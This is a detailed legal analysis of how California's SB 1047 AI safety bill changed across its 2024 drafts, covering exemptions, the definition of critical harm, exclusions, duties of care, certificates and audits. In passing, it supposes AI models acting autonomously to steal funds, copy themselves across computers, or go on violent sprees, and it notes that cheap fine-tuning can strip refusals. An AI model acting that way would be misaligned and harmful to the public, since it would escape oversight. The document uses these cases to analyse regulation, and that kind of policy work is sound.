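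The second certificate was due by the earlier of two deadlines, though the wording that combines them is clumsy. One deadline was 30 days after the model's release. The other was 90 days, apparently counted from the developer's decision about the exemption. If a developer made that decision on March 1 and released the model on March 15, the 90 days would end on May 30 and the 30 days on April 14, so it would have to file by April 14.

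This certificate had also become more demanding. In the April 16 text, a developer filed it only after concluding that its model qualified for the exemption. By June 5, the developer had to file it whatever the test results. The state would therefore also receive the results of models that failed, soon after release instead of having to wait for the annual certificate. The change must have come in the April 30 or May 16 print, because the June 5 print shows no trace of the older wording.

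Developers had to make all three certifications under penalty of perjury. A developer that failed to file a certificate could face the bill's civil penalties, but only for violations on or after January 1, 2026.

A developer faced a larger problem if it based its exemption on careless testing. An unreasonable exemption removed none of its duties, so the developer might discover that it had been required to provide all the safeguards from the start and had provided none.

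A developer with a valid exemption still had to reevaluate its safeguards and report some safety incidents, as under the February text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection overstated the exemption when it described an exempt model as not subject to any of the bill's downstream requirements.

### The "catch-22"

The best-known objection to the exemption concerned its timing. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress raised an early form of it in an April letter, *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), complaining that developers had to judge a model's capabilities before training, when these were not yet "even truly knowable".

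The California Chamber of Commerce later turned this into a claim that the bill made training impossible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes its argument, which has three steps:

1. A developer can find out whether a model has a hazardous capability only by testing it.
2. It can test the model only after training it, at least in a controlled environment.
3. It may not train the model until it has determined that the model qualifies for the exemption.

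If all three were true, no developer could ever train a covered model. The Chamber called this "a perpetual catch-22".

The third step is false. From April 16 a developer "may" seek the exemption before training, and nothing in the bill prohibited training without one. The next subdivision lists what a developer must do before it trains a covered model "that is not the subject of a limited duty exemption". That list would have no purpose if such training were illegal. Under the subdivision after it, the developer tests the model when training ends and decides whether it qualifies. A developer could therefore adopt the safeguards, train, test and then obtain the exemption. The Chamber's own coalition had acknowledged in May that the exemption was "permissive" and that a developer without one had to comply with the safeguards.

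The first two steps are difficult because nobody can test a model before training it, so an early exemption had to rest on a prediction. The bill still addressed this mainly by letting a company compare the new model with one already cleared or one too small to be covered. A company repeating what a competitor had already done could use this comparison, but one training the most capable model yet could not, because no exempt model would be as capable.

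The June 5 amendments also made the comparison harder to apply. The definition of a covered model no longer included the general benchmarks the route had relied on, and the bill did not define "general capability". The division's guidance was supposed to fill this gap, using information about how much computing had gone into models with and without hazardous capabilities, but it was not due until July 2026, six months after civil penalties became available.

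Developers of the most advanced models would usually have received the exemption after training, if at all. By then they would already have paid for the security, the shutdown capability and the protocol. The exemption would still have spared them the release safeguards and the annual certificates, which might continue for years. This supports a complaint that the bill imposed early costs on developers of models that later proved harmless, which is a much weaker claim than the Chamber's.

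Developers that never sought an exemption faced a milder form of the timing problem. The bill barred them from training a model while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, so they also had to judge a model that did not yet exist. But they could reduce that risk without knowing exactly what the model would be able to do, for example by keeping it on secured computers until the tests were complete. Such precautions did not help a developer qualify for the exemption, because it had to predict that the model would lack a hazardous capability.

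The Assembly committee's staff accepted the objection anyway. They called the timing confusing and quoted the Chamber at length, but did not mention the second determination after training. The committee's amendments removed the exemption two weeks later.

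## The June 20 text: "critical harm" replaces "hazardous capability"

The June 20 text gave "critical harm" its own definition, deleted the definition of "hazardous capability" and abolished the limited duty exemption. All three changes came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose staff set them out in an analysis for a hearing on June 18. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing shows that Wiener accepted the committee's amendments, "including the removal of limited duty exemption". The committee then voted 8–0 to pass the amended bill, according to Plural Policy, a site that tracks state legislation.

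The staff attached the full proposed text to their analysis. The official June 20 print may differ slightly in wording, but the main phrases remained. A digest reproduced by Plural Policy, apparently from the July 3 print, still refers to a model that "can cause or enable a critical harm" and to a certificate under penalty of perjury.

### Why the committee changed the term

The committee explained that the bill had "alternated between" two terms for the danger, "hazardous capability" and "critical harm". "Critical harm" only referred to the list of harms under "hazardous capability", which itself meant little more than the capability to enable one of them. The committee wanted to simplify the language by writing everything in terms of "a covered model's capability to cause or enable various critical harms".

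That phrase still contains the word "capability", and the heading above it refers to "risk". The committee was apparently not trying to choose between capability, harm and risk. Its summary of the main amendments lists the end of the exemption first and does not mention the new term, except perhaps as part of "clarifying the bill's language and scope".

The change was still substantive, because the old definition contained two conditions that the list of harms did not. These were the counterfactual test and the paragraph that counted capabilities only outside experts could bring out. When the committee deleted the definition, it removed both conditions and had to decide what to put in their place.

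The old term seems to have survived in one clause. A developer's testing plan still had to address the possibility of someone using the model to build another model in a way that "may generate hazardous capabilities", although the bill no longer defined that term. This was probably an oversight. In the enrolled text, which LegiPlex reproduces, the same clause refers to a critical harm.

### The new definition

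The table compares the committee's definition with the one in LegiPlex's copy of the June 5 print.

| Element | June 5: hazardous capability | June 20: critical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the model | Capability of a covered model "to be used to enable" a listed harm | A listed harm "caused or enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative" |
| Weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
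| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| Autonomous conduct | $500 million of damage by conduct that would violate the Penal Code and that injures someone, steals property or damages it | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from conduct that would be a serious or violent felony |
| Catch-all | Other "grave threats" of comparable severity | Other "grave harms" of comparable severity |

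The word "caused" made the definition fit crimes by autonomous models, which the phrase "used to enable" had not suited. The committee took that danger seriously and began its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems".

The definition now described an event, but developers had duties before any such event occurred, because almost every duty concerned the risk of a critical harm.

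#### Casualties, felonies and threats

Adding mass casualties widened the second and third harms. An attack on a hospital network that killed hundreds of patients but did only $80 million of damage would have fallen short of the June 5 threshold for cyberattacks, so a prosecutor would have needed the catch-all. The new text would have covered the attack directly because of the deaths.

The weapons entry still covered only casualties, although the Future of Life Institute had asked for a change. A radiological bomb that made part of a city uninhabitable without killing anyone would have qualified only under the catch-all, if at all.

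The words "serious or violent felony" narrowed the third harm considerably. California's lists of serious and violent felonies include murder, robbery and arson but not ordinary theft, however large the sum. If a model acting on its own had stolen $600 million from private investors' accounts, the June 5 text would have covered it as a theft of property. The new text probably would not have, unless a court accepted the theft as a comparable grave harm. The committee did not explain this choice, and the July 3 print reworded the entry again.

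Replacing "threats" with "harms" made the catch-all consistent with the rest of the definition. A model that had copied itself onto thousands of computers but not yet damaged anything might have been a grave threat without having caused a grave harm. The developer would still have had to consider what the copies might do next, because its duties concerned risk.

#### Copies and modified versions

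The June 20 text made the developer responsible for both the covered model and its derivatives, which closed what the committee called a loophole. The June 5 text had counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative model and placed most of its duties on developers of nonderivative models. Under a literal reading, a company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and used the copy without taking on those duties.

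This also changed how the bill treated modifications by other people. Previously, a capability counted if outside experts could bring it out, however much effort that took. The new text instead counted harms caused by derivatives, and a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A model fine-tuned with more than that was a covered model in its own right, and whoever had fine-tuned it became the developer and took over the duties.

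The June 5 text set the limit at 25 percent of the computing used to train the original model. That equals the new fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations if the original was trained with 1.2 × 10^26. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the old limit would have been 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the new one. The fixed limit therefore reduced the original developer's responsibility for the largest models and slightly increased it for models just above the 10^26 threshold.

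The committee doubted that developers could meet even this responsibility. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's guidance indicated that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the original data. The bill made the developer answer for fine-tuning with up to almost a third of the computing used in the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It left the limit in place and proposed letting the Frontier Model Division adjust it from 2027.

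### From the counterfactual test to an exclusion for public information

The committee gave a separate reason for removing the counterfactual test, under which a harm counted only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. It argued that with the test in place, the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

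The example fits the June 5 text imperfectly, because that text measured autonomous harm only in dollars and a single robot with a knife would almost certainly have fallen short of $500 million. But the reasoning is sound, because when a model acts on its own, there may be no attacker for the test to compare. Under the old test, the developer of a model that set fire to a city could have argued in its defense that a person with matches could do the same.

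Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant the test only to exclude information that a person could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore replaced the test with an exclusion limited to information. If a covered model's output led to a disaster, the harm would not count as long as the information in that output was "otherwise publicly accessible".

The two rules agree about a chatbot that repeats a textbook, but they can give different answers in harder cases:

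| What the model contributes to a listed harm | Counterfactual test | Exclusion for public information |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats a page from a chemistry textbook | Harm does not count | Harm does not count |
| It combines hundreds of public papers into instructions that a novice can follow | Harm counts if the novice would have had much more trouble without a covered model | Harm arguably does not count, because each fact was already public |
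| It carries out a cyberattack that a hired hacker could have done just as easily | Harm does not count | Harm counts, because the model did more than output information |
| It supplies a weapon design that nobody has published | Harm counts if the design makes the attack much easier | Harm counts |

The new rule is stricter for developers in the third row, which repeats the robot problem. It may be more lenient in the second row, a possibility the committee did not discuss. Much of the worry about AI and biological weapons concerns the kind of help in that row, where a model spares a novice months of searching and explains what an expert would understand at once. The old test measured how much easier the model made the task. The exclusion asked only whether the information was accessible, and a developer could have argued that it was, even if a person would have needed years of training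 to find and assemble it. The Attorney General could have answered that the finished instructions were themselves new information, and the text did not settle which of them was right.

The committee admitted two other flaws:

- **Protection from liability.** The exclusion meant that advanced AI would in effect inherit some of the protections that websites have under Section 230, a federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. The comparison is loose, since Section 230 does not depend on whether the same material is available elsewhere, but both rules excuse a company for passing on information that other people created.
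- **Information from other AI models.** The exclusion did not consider where public information came from. If one covered model invented a method for making a toxin and a user posted it on a forum, every other developer could have called the method publicly accessible. The old test was better in this respect, because it imagined a world without covered models, or from June 5 without dangerous ones.

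The exclusion also mentioned only information that "a covered model outputs", not information from a derivative, and the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. On a literal reading, a company that used copies of a model to serve its users could not have relied on the exclusion for the copies' answers. Wiener promised to keep working on the language, and it was rewritten in later versions of the bill.

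Removing the test also left no minimum for how much a model had to contribute to have "enabled" a harm. For example, conspirators planning a nerve gas attack might use a covered model to translate their messages. The old test would have excluded this case, because any translation program could have done the same. The new exclusion does not clearly apply, because the messages are private. A court might well have decided that translation does not "enable" an attack, but the definition did not require that reading until August, when the legislature changed the phrase to "materially enabled".

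### What developers had to test and do

The new term ran through the section on developers' duties, where the committee also made changes that the term did not require.

| Duty | June 5 text | June 20 text |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the safety and security protocol | Reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that safeguards will prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model or derivative that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm |
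| What the tests must support | The model has no hazardous capability and will not come close to one | Neither the model nor its derivatives pose such a risk |
| Margin for safety | Required | Dropped |
| Detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | Required | Required |
| Official guidance | Implement it | Consider it |
| Starting to train | Refrain if an unreasonable risk remains | No equivalent ban |
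| After training | Test whether the model qualifies for an exemption | Assess whether the model is "reasonably capable of causing a critical harm" |
| Release | Refrain if an unreasonable risk remains | "Shall not" release if there is an unreasonable risk |

Two companies might have models that give equally good help with a pathogen. One offers its model only through a website, where it blocks dangerous questions and watches for suspicious users. The other lets anyone download its model and remove the refusals. The earlier tests for a hazardous capability should give the same result for both, but under the new tests for an unreasonable risk, the first model might pass and the second might fail.

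The June 5 text already gave developers a second route, under which a model could have hazardous capabilities if the safeguards were good enough, so the change was smaller than it looks. The committee merged the two routes into a single standard of risk. A developer could now cite low capability, strong safeguards, or a combination of the two as reasons why a model's risk might be acceptable.

The committee may have dropped the margin for safety because a risk standard sets no fixed level of capability for developers to stay safely below. But the committee could have kept a margin in another form, for example by requiring developers to assume that their tests had missed something. The bill also did not define "unreasonable risk", so developers still had to decide how much danger was too much, and a court could disagree.

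The clause on third-party replication became harder to apply. An outside laboratory can repeat a test in which novices attempt a task with the model's help, but not a company's judgment that few of its customers are terrorists or that its monitoring will catch them. The clause required enough detail to replicate "the testing procedure", which would have covered the laboratory work but perhaps not the company's reasoning from the results to a finding about risk.

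#### Before training

The committee removed, without comment, the rule against training a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It replaced the rule with a general duty to take "other reasonable measures" to prevent models and derivatives from posing unreasonable risks.

A developer could therefore train a model that it expected to be dangerous, as long as it met the other duties. Before training began, it still needed security against theft, the ability to shut the model down and a written protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not *produce* a model that posed an unreasonable risk. So the developer still had to forecast the model's risk before training, but the forecast was now part of the protocol instead of a ban, and the developer could rely on measures that it would take later.

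#### Before use

The June 20 text kept the capability test in another form, as a duty to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing a critical harm, but the test had less effect than before. Under the June 5 text, the test result determined whether a model was exempt from most of the bill. Under the June 20 text, every developer had the same duties whatever the result, and could release a model capable of causing a critical harm if the remaining risk was not unreasonable.

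This duty was carelessly drafted, because it covered a model's capability of "causing" a critical harm but not of enabling one. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent enables an attack that a person then carries out, so on a strict reading the assessment did not cover the danger that people discussed most. The duty to put safeguards in place had the same gap. The protocol's tests and the ban on release covered both causing and enabling, which made the omission less serious.

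The developer also had to make the assessment before "using" the model, but assessing a model requires running it. A court would presumably have allowed test runs, but the bill did not provide for them.

#### The ban on release

The committee worried that the old text, which told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, might only require them to try their best not to. It cited the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which defines "refrain" partly as keeping oneself from "following a passing impulse". The new text instead stated that a developer "shall not" use such a model commercially or publicly, or make it available for such use.

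This worry seems overstated, because the June 5 text already said that a developer "shall" refrain, and a court would probably have read that as a prohibition. Other changes mattered more. The new ban covered any unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "can cause or enable" a critical harm, including harm the model caused on its own, which the old ban had left out.

The new ban no longer mentioned "widespread" use. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out in July that the bill did not mention private or not-for-profit use, and found it unclear how the restriction would affect companies that use their models in-house. A company might have argued that using a dangerous model for its own research was neither public nor commercial use. This matters because a model that acts on its own can hurt people even if it is not on sale, as the robot example shows.

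#### Safety incidents

The new term also affected what developers had to report within 72 hours. Under the June 5 text, the theft of a covered model without an exemption was automatically a safety incident. The committee's text counted an incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". If an employee took home a laptop containing a copy of such a model and the company recovered it unopened, the old text required a report, but under the new text the company could argue that the risk had never increased. The new text therefore narrowed which incidents had to be reported, but it also extended the duty to models that would previously have been exempt.

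### What the certificates had to contain

The June 20 text now required a developer to file its first certificate within 30 days of making a model publicly or commercially available, and another every year for as long as the model, or a derivative under the developer's control, remained in use or available. All certificates were still made under penalty of perjury. The text dropped the separate certificates for exemptions, and with them the requirement to certify the specific methods and results of the capability tests. The Frontier Model Division would still have received the testing plan, because developers had to send it their protocols.

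The annual certificate had previously described the hazardous capabilities that a model had or might have. It now had to describe:

- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives "may reasonably cause or enable";
- the outcome of the assessment before use;
- the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harms;
- how the signing officer had checked that the company complied, including the documents reviewed, the tests performed and the contact details of any outside parties relied on;
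- from 2028, a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division.

Under the first item, an officer now had to describe the harm that a model might enable, such as a blackout. A test can show that a model finds flaws in power grid software, but whether a blackout follows also depends on things outside the model.

Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, similarly objected that under the next print, developers would risk criminal liability by signing a statement that depended on an "ambiguous definition of critical harm" and covered "infinite time and application scope". The claim about infinite scope is an exaggeration, because the developer renewed the certificate every year and had to describe only harms that the model might "reasonably" cause or enable. An honest forecast that turned out to be wrong would not have been perjury either. But the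 new wording did require a judgment about the outside world, while the old definition had at least nominally concerned the model.

By contrast, the required description of the officer's checks gave the state something concrete to verify, because it could establish whether the officer had read the test reports listed in the certificate. This requirement was unrelated to the change of definition.

### The end of the limited duty exemption

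The committee gave two reasons for abolishing the exemption, which had freed developers from most of the bill's duties for models without a hazardous capability. The first, a supposed "catch-22" about testing a model before training it, misread the bill. The second was that SB 1047 rested on the idea that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". All developers of covered models would now have to create a governance program and do basic risk assessments.

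The second argument is better but still incomplete. A size threshold can select models for examination without implying that all of them are dangerous. According to the same analysis, models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously. The committee responded by letting the division update the threshold each year from 2027. An update would have released a whole class of models at once, but only after the division had written a regulation, whereas the exemption had released individual models as soon as their developers could justify it.

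In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz argued that the exemption in a previous version of the bill had done an "excellent job" of handling false positives, meaning models large enough to be covered but not dangerous. If a model was behind others that had no hazardous capabilities, he wrote, "all you had to do was point that out". He complained that critics had willfully misrepresented the clause.

The argument against removing the exemption is that safeguards, certificates and audits cost money and prevent nothing if a model cannot help anyone cause a disaster. The cost would have fallen hardest on companies that spend more than $100 million on a model but remain behind the leaders. Under the earlier text, these companies could have claimed an exemption before training by comparing their model with one already cleared. The June 20 text would have required them to take the full set of precautions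 from the start.

A developer could still have argued in its protocol that a model no more capable than existing harmless ones poses no unreasonable risk, and the bill required security only in proportion to the risk. For such a model, the remaining burden might have been mostly paperwork, although the developer would still have needed the shutdown capability, annual certificates and audits.

The committee insisted that the duties were "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, broadly matched national and international guidelines, and were similar to procedures the companies already claimed to follow. If the duties were that light, losing the exemption did not matter much, but a careless developer would also have gained little from having it, which weakens the case for abolishing it.

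Removing the exemption added at least some safety, because developers would sometimes have been wrong about which models were harmless. In a hypothetical case, 20 developers claim the exemption, 19 of them correctly, and the duties would cost each of them $5 million a year. Abolishing the exemption would cost the 19 developers of harmless models $95 million a year and put safeguards around one dangerous model whose developer had missed the danger. That might be worth the money if the dangerous model could cause a disaster on the scale of those the bill lists, but it might not be if the safeguards would probably fail anyway. Neither the committee nor its critics estimated how often developers would make such mistakes.

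The new text removed the exemption and the protection for developers who made good-faith errors about it, and did not add similar protection for honest mistakes about risk. It also dropped the rule that made a developer responsible for any danger a rival had already identified.

The new definition did not require any of this. The committee could have kept the exemption and offered it to models that cannot cause or enable a critical harm. Elsewhere in its text, it told an advisory committee to write evaluation guidelines for open-source models that "lack the ability to cause or enable critical harms".

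## The July and August texts: material enabling, reasonable care and the end of the perjury certificate

Legislators amended the June 20 definition of critical harm in two rounds, which commentaries often treat as one. The first came after the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill with amendments on July 2 by 9 votes to 1, according to Plural Policy. The July 3 version reworded the clauses on harms from cyberattacks and from autonomous models.

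Most of the other changes come from amendments that Wiener made on August 15 and the legislature printed on August 19. Nathan Calvin gives the reason for each in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was a senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He does not list the new wording for cyberattacks or autonomous models, which is consistent with that wording dating from July.

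The August 22 print changed only provisions on the state board's members. According to LegiPlex's comparison, the print's definition of critical harm is identical to the one in the enrolled bill.

| Element | July 3 print | August 19 print |
|---|---|---|
| Link between model and harm | Caused or enabled | Caused or materially enabled |
| Ban on release | Covers any unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm | Covers any unreasonable risk that a model "will" cause or materially enable one |
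| Uses under the ban | Commercial or public | Anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance |
| Main standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Annual filing | Certificate under penalty of perjury, sent to the Frontier Model Division | Statement of compliance, sent to the Attorney General |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Civil penalties | Available without harm or imminent danger | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent danger |

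### The final definition of critical harm

The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists four kinds of harm. Each counts only if it is "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative":

1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties result.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model either conducts them or provides "precise instructions" for them.
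3. A model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be one of certain crimes if a human committed it.
4. Some other grave harm to public safety and security is of comparable severity.

#### "Materially enabled"

The June text set no minimum for how much a model had to contribute to a harm, so even translating conspirators' messages might have counted as enabling their attack. The later addition of "materially" probably excludes that case.

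The bill does not define "materially". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, took "materially enabled" to mean making a significant contribution without which the outcome would have been different. He thought courts would probably have read "enabled" alone the same way.

On this reading, the amendment restored much of the counterfactual test that the Privacy Committee had deleted in June, but only for harms that people cause with a model's help. The word "materially" does not modify "caused", so the developer of the knife-wielding robot in the committee's example still could not argue that a person might have done the stabbing instead.

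The old test also left other dangerous covered models out of the comparison, so a developer could not defend its model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival. The final text specifies no comparison, so a company whose model was used to design a pathogen could have argued that the model made no material difference because a rival's would have helped just as much. A court might have rejected this argument by asking whether the model was a substantial factor in the attack, as California courts commonly do in injury cases, but the bill did not require courts to do so.

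#### Cyberattacks

The June text covered any sufficiently damaging cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model caused or enabled. A model that taught a future attacker how computer networks work might have enabled the attack in some sense. The later requirement of "precise instructions" ruled out such general help.

It may also rule out more serious help, such as a model finding an unknown flaw in the software that runs a power grid, which skilled hackers then exploit with an attack they write themselves. The model would not have conducted the attack, and a description of a flaw is arguably not an instruction for exploiting it. The Attorney General might have needed the catch-all entry to cover that case.

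#### Autonomous conduct

In June the committee had limited this harm to conduct that would be a serious or violent felony, which probably excluded a model's theft of $600 million from investors' accounts. The final version covers conduct that results in death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss. The conduct must also match a crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the act of soliciting or aiding such a crime. Theft requires intent and causes property loss, so the final version again covers the $600 million theft. It excludes offenses that a person can commit through ordinary carelessness.

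The phrase "limited human oversight" also settled whether the text covered a model that someone checked only occasionally. If an employee glances at a trading model's log once a day, the developer could hardly deny that oversight is limited, even if it might dispute that the model acts autonomously.

The entry no longer included the June 5 phrase about a human "with the necessary mental state", which had required courts to assume a guilty mind. Without it, a developer could argue that an unauthorized transfer by a model is not a crime unless someone shows the equivalent of intent. A court would probably have rejected that argument, because the entry would then cover almost nothing.

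### The three exclusions

#### Publicly accessible information

The June text excluded "otherwise publicly accessible" information, which arguably protected even a model that turned scattered public papers into instructions for a novice. The final text excludes information only if it is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or derivative. Calvin's example of what would now count as a critical harm is the use of an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to make and release a bioweapon.

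The new wording also mentions information that a derivative outputs, so a company that serves its users from copies of a model could rely on the exclusion. The June text had left this in doubt.

The amendment was less clear about new information that a covered model generates and a user then posts on a forum. The forum is a source other than a covered model, so a developer could claim the exclusion. The Attorney General could answer that the information still comes from a covered model.

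The "ordinary person" standard puts developers at a disadvantage. Many human experts can write malicious software but an ordinary person cannot, so the exclusion does not apply to a model that merely matches those experts. A developer could object that this treats an existing skill as a new danger. The best reply is that experts are few, while a model can offer the same skill to everyone with access to it. The other conditions also limit the standard's effect, because the model's help must still be material and the resulting harm enormous.

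#### Combination with other software

The second exclusion applies to systems that combine a covered model with other programs or models. A harm from such a system does not count if the covered model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause it.

The bill needed an exclusion like this because it counted a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a derivative. Suppose a chemical plant's control system includes a covered model that summarizes maintenance reports. A fault in an unrelated part of the system opens the wrong valve and kills hundreds of people. The whole system might count as a derivative, in which case a derivative would have caused mass casualties. The exclusion protects the model's developer because the summaries contributed nothing to the system's ability to open valves. Calvin's overview of the August changes does not mention the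 exclusion, so the exclusion may date from July.

#### The developer's own conduct

The third exclusion covers harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin gives the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model until it is highly dangerous. If that person could have built the dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer is not responsible.

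The clause mentions storage, so a developer remains answerable for a model stolen from a badly protected server. But it also mentions creation, and any harm a model does depends on someone having created it. On a broad reading, the clause therefore excludes very little beyond what the word "materially" already excluded. Calvin presents it as a clarification that the bill did not override ordinary injury law.

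#### A probable mistake about cheap modifications

The August text seems to contain an error in its definition of a derivative, on which the definition of critical harm relies. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning both used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A copy that someone spent $500 fine-tuning until it stopped refusing dangerous requests was therefore neither a covered model nor, under that clause, a derivative.

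They probably meant the reverse. Calvin describes $10 million as the amount below which a person who fine-tunes a model has no duties, which is a reason to keep the original developer responsible for versions fine-tuned for less. The gap might not have mattered much in court, because the original model could have "materially enabled" a harm that someone caused with the altered copy, and the developer's testing plan still had to address modifications after training.

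### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Until August, the developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August text instead required the protocol to specify protections and procedures that, if successfully carried out, would fulfill the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. This changed the standard from the confidence a reader could place in the protocol to the developer's conduct.

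The two standards can lead to different results when the science of testing is weak. Suppose a developer runs every available test and hires outside experts, but nobody can tell whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen. The protocol provides little assurance despite this work. Under a standard of care, the developer can defend itself by showing that it did what a reasonable company would have done. It might still lose, because a reasonable company might have waited for better tests.

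Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing injury law. Courts therefore had long experience with it, whereas the bill had defined reasonable assurance only as less than full or practical certainty.

The final text also told courts what to look at. Four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive":

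- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models;
- the quality and rigor of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm.

The comparison with other developers would have put pressure on a company that was less careful than its rivals. It would have put less pressure on the leading companies if they were all careless in the same way, although the words "not conclusive" would have allowed a court to find the whole industry negligent.

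Companies already owed a general duty of ordinary care. Mowshowitz argued that the bill still added something, because after a disaster a court would have the protocol and the risk assessment as evidence, and the Attorney General would have clear standing to sue. The bill also attached the duty to specific steps before release, whereas ordinary injury law usually applies only after someone has been harmed.

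Under one important rule, a developer "shall not" release a model if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. Read literally, the rule did not depend on care, so a developer that tested carefully but missed the danger would still have violated it. A court might have avoided that result by holding that a risk nobody could have discovered is not unreasonable.

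### The final testing and record duties

Before training, the protocol had to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the covered model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and whether its derivatives did. The procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". The protocol also had to describe how the tests dealt with modifications after training, and with the possibility that someone would use the model to build another model that was dangerous.

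In the earlier texts, the protocol had to name specific tests and results that would be good enough. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative, so a developer may not be able to specify its tests in advance. The August text therefore moved the specifics to a later stage. Before the model went into use, the developer had to:

- assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling" a critical harm;
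- record the specific tests and results behind that assessment, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure;
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to make the model's actions and any resulting critical harm traceable to it.

The material enabling test is still a test of capability. The June version had left out models that could only enable a critical harm, and this test covers them.

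The developer had to keep the test records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Records for a model on the market from 2026 to 2029 would have to be kept until 2034. But the developer did not have to publish the records or send them to the state, so outsiders could have replicated the tests only if they obtained the records some other way. The auditor had a right to see unredacted material where necessary.

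These duties applied before any use "not exclusively related to" training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. The June text had required a developer to assess a model before "using" it, which on a strict reading prohibited test runs. The exception for evaluation fixed this. The phrase also covered private use, which settled Foley & Lardner's question about in-house models. Under the August text, a company had to assess a model before using it for its own research, and could not use it if the risk was unreasonable.

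The ban on release also moved further away from capability. The July 3 print prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the August text changed "can" to "will". If a model is capable of explaining how to build a weapon but has strong filters and is available only to vetted customers, there may be a considerable risk that it *can* enable an attack but very little risk that it *will*. In June the committee had already allowed developers to rely on safeguards, but the Attorney General could still have argued from the word "can" that capability alone was enough, and the August text removed that argument.

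### The statement of compliance and the audits

The August amendments replaced the certificate signed under penalty of perjury with a "statement of compliance". The chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign it, and its contents hardly changed. It covered the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, the outcome of the assessment before use, the risk that the protocol would fall short, and the officer's own checks.

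The bill no longer created any new criminal liability, according to Calvin, but existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies still applied. An officer who knowingly lied could still have been in legal trouble. Honest mistakes had not been perjury under the earlier texts either, so in practice the change mostly offered reassurance.

With the Frontier Model Division gone, developers would submit the statement to the Attorney General. The 30-day deadline for the first statement could now also start when the model was first used for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. Annual statements were still due only while the model or a derivative was in commercial or public use, or available for such use, so a company that used a model only for internal research might have had to file just once.

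The developer also had to publish its protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General. It could redact what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could ask for the full version. Under the earlier texts, only the division would have received the protocol. Publication would have let outside researchers read at least part of it.

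Annual audits by an independent third party were to begin on January 1, 2026, two years earlier than in the July 3 print. Calvin's overview leaves out this change, one of the few in August that made the bill stricter. The auditor's report had to include:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any violations the auditor had found;
- an assessment of the company's internal controls;
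- the lead auditor's signature.

The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Auditors who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in the report could face civil penalties. The Government Operations Agency would have set binding rules for audits, while the division could only have given guidance.

### Anthropic's letter and the limits on penalties

Much of the August package was a response to a letter that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent on July 23 to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, chair of the Appropriations Committee. In the letter, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and asked for less enforcement before any harm had occurred.

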